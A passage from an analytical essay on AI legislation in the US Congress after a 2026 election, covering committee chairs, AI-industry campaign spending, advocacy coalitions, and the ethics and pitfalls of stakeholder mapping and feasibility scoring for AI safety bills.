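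A bill first has to get out of committee. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists Maria Cantwell as the expected chair of Senate Commerce, which makes her proposal for standards and tests before release much more likely to reach a vote there. The House has not yet settled who will handle AI. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, said in September that Congress had to hurry. In October he declined to rule out a special panel on AI. According to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite, some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against such a panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

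A special panel could help a bill pass faster, but if it can only hold hearings, the standing committees can still block the bill. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House Science Committee, named AI as one of her legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, though she expects politics to make it harder. The original FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce. If both committees claim the next version, supporters will need two chairs to agree when one might have been enough. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea.

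The election probably raised the salience of AI in Congress. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, though, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on model testing. In the invented example, raising the congressional majority's salience from 50 to 80 lifts the weighted mean from 45.8 to 48.1 but leaves the president's limit at 25, so greater interest in Congress doesn't by itself get a bill signed.

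Committee chairs can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Democrats and outside groups have signalled that the new majority will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. If a committee compelled a developer to hand over its internal test results, Congress would learn some of what an evaluation law would reveal, and the findings might sway undecided senators. But investigations of the administration and the chip maker Nvidia will compete for the same staff and hearing days.

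### What did the campaign money change?

Nobody can yet say with any confidence how much the two AI networks affected the election, on which they spent tens of millions of dollars. Counting how many of their candidates won would be a poor measure, because committees prefer to back likely winners. Suppose a committee supported 20 candidates and 19 won, but 18 would have won anyway. It could advertise a success rate of 95 per cent after changing the result of one race. A strong year for one party makes the count even less reliable, because every committee that backed that party's candidates looks effective.

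A better test would compare similar candidates in similar districts who did and did not receive the money. But donors choose candidates partly for their views, so a member who votes against audits after receiving help from Leading the Future might have voted that way without it. An analyst could look for members who changed position after receiving the money, or after a network spent heavily against a colleague. Spending can also influence people who fear becoming a target but never become one, and spending records don't show that effect.

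The money has already affected the fight over committee posts, though perhaps not as the donors hoped. Days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to keep allies of the big technology companies from chairing key committees. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that the groups want chairs who refuse money from industry super PACs, back mandatory safeguards and oppose federal pre-emption of stronger state laws. If the leaders agreed, a donation that helped elect a candidate could later keep that member from chairing a committee. Neither leader had responded when Bolden wrote.

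Encode signed the September letter and Americans for Responsible Innovation published it, and both helped to organise this one. Working together twice in two months is better evidence of a coalition than their shared opinions are. Demand Progress, another organiser, said voters had "resoundingly rejected" letting AI billionaires write the rules. But AI came up in only an estimated 40 per cent of congressional races, according to Bolden, and people had many other reasons to vote against the president's party.

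### Who uses the map, and for what

According to its own help page, PolicyMaker helps users get what they want but can't determine whether their goal is right or fair. Both sides of a dispute can use it, and the strategies it suggests include ways to "minimize opposition".

An official can reduce opposition honestly by changing a clause that would do real harm or by compensating people who would lose. But the same map also helps anyone who wants to break up a coalition. For example, an offer to trade state laws for a federal testing rule could split the September signatories. A legislator who knows this can write a bill that protects state laws on children, but a lobbyist can also use it to start an argument by offering the trade without intending to accept the testing rule.

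Keeping the map secret gives the advantage to whoever can afford to commission one. Publishing all of it could expose interviewees and reveal the concessions that an actor would accept if pressed. A reasonable compromise is to publish entries that rest on public records and withhold what people disclosed in confidence. Reich and Campos add that the project may need ethical review and that analysts should get interviewees' informed consent and mask their identities. They also note that people may refuse to reveal a position because they don't want to help their opponents. Interviewees can judge that risk only if they know who is paying for the analysis, so the analyst ought to tell them.

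Forecasting formulas give an actor with no power a weight of zero, so its wishes can't change the result. That is acceptable in a prediction, but officials often use the same map to decide whom to consult. A hospital patient whose records are exposed by an AI-assisted cyberattack has as much at stake as an investor, but would vanish from a table sorted by power. PolicyMaker's guidance is to include affected groups even if nobody has organised them. A column for how much each group stands to lose would make them harder to forget.

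A low score can also bring about the failure it predicts. If an analyst rates a bill's chances at 10 per cent, funders may support something else and legislators may put their effort elsewhere, which reduces the bill's chances. The loss can be large across many proposals. If a foundation rejected ten independent proposals as infeasible, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing, there would be a 65 per cent chance that it had rejected at least one that would have become law (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65).

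Positions can change faster than analysts update their scores. An analyst who scored a release gate in June 2026 and never updated the score would have been discouraging the gate's supporters in September, just as OpenAI softened its position. A feasibility score should therefore include a date and a short list of events that would make the analyst redo it, such as a serious accident or a change in the president's advisers.

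The choice of which bill to support also depends on how much harm each would prevent. Suppose a weak bill has a 60 per cent chance of passing and a strong one 15 per cent, but the strong one would prevent five times as much harm. If supporters can pursue only one, the strong bill has the larger expected benefit, 0.75 against 0.6, counting the harm the weak bill would prevent as 1. A supporter might still prefer the weak bill because it could be in force before the next accident.
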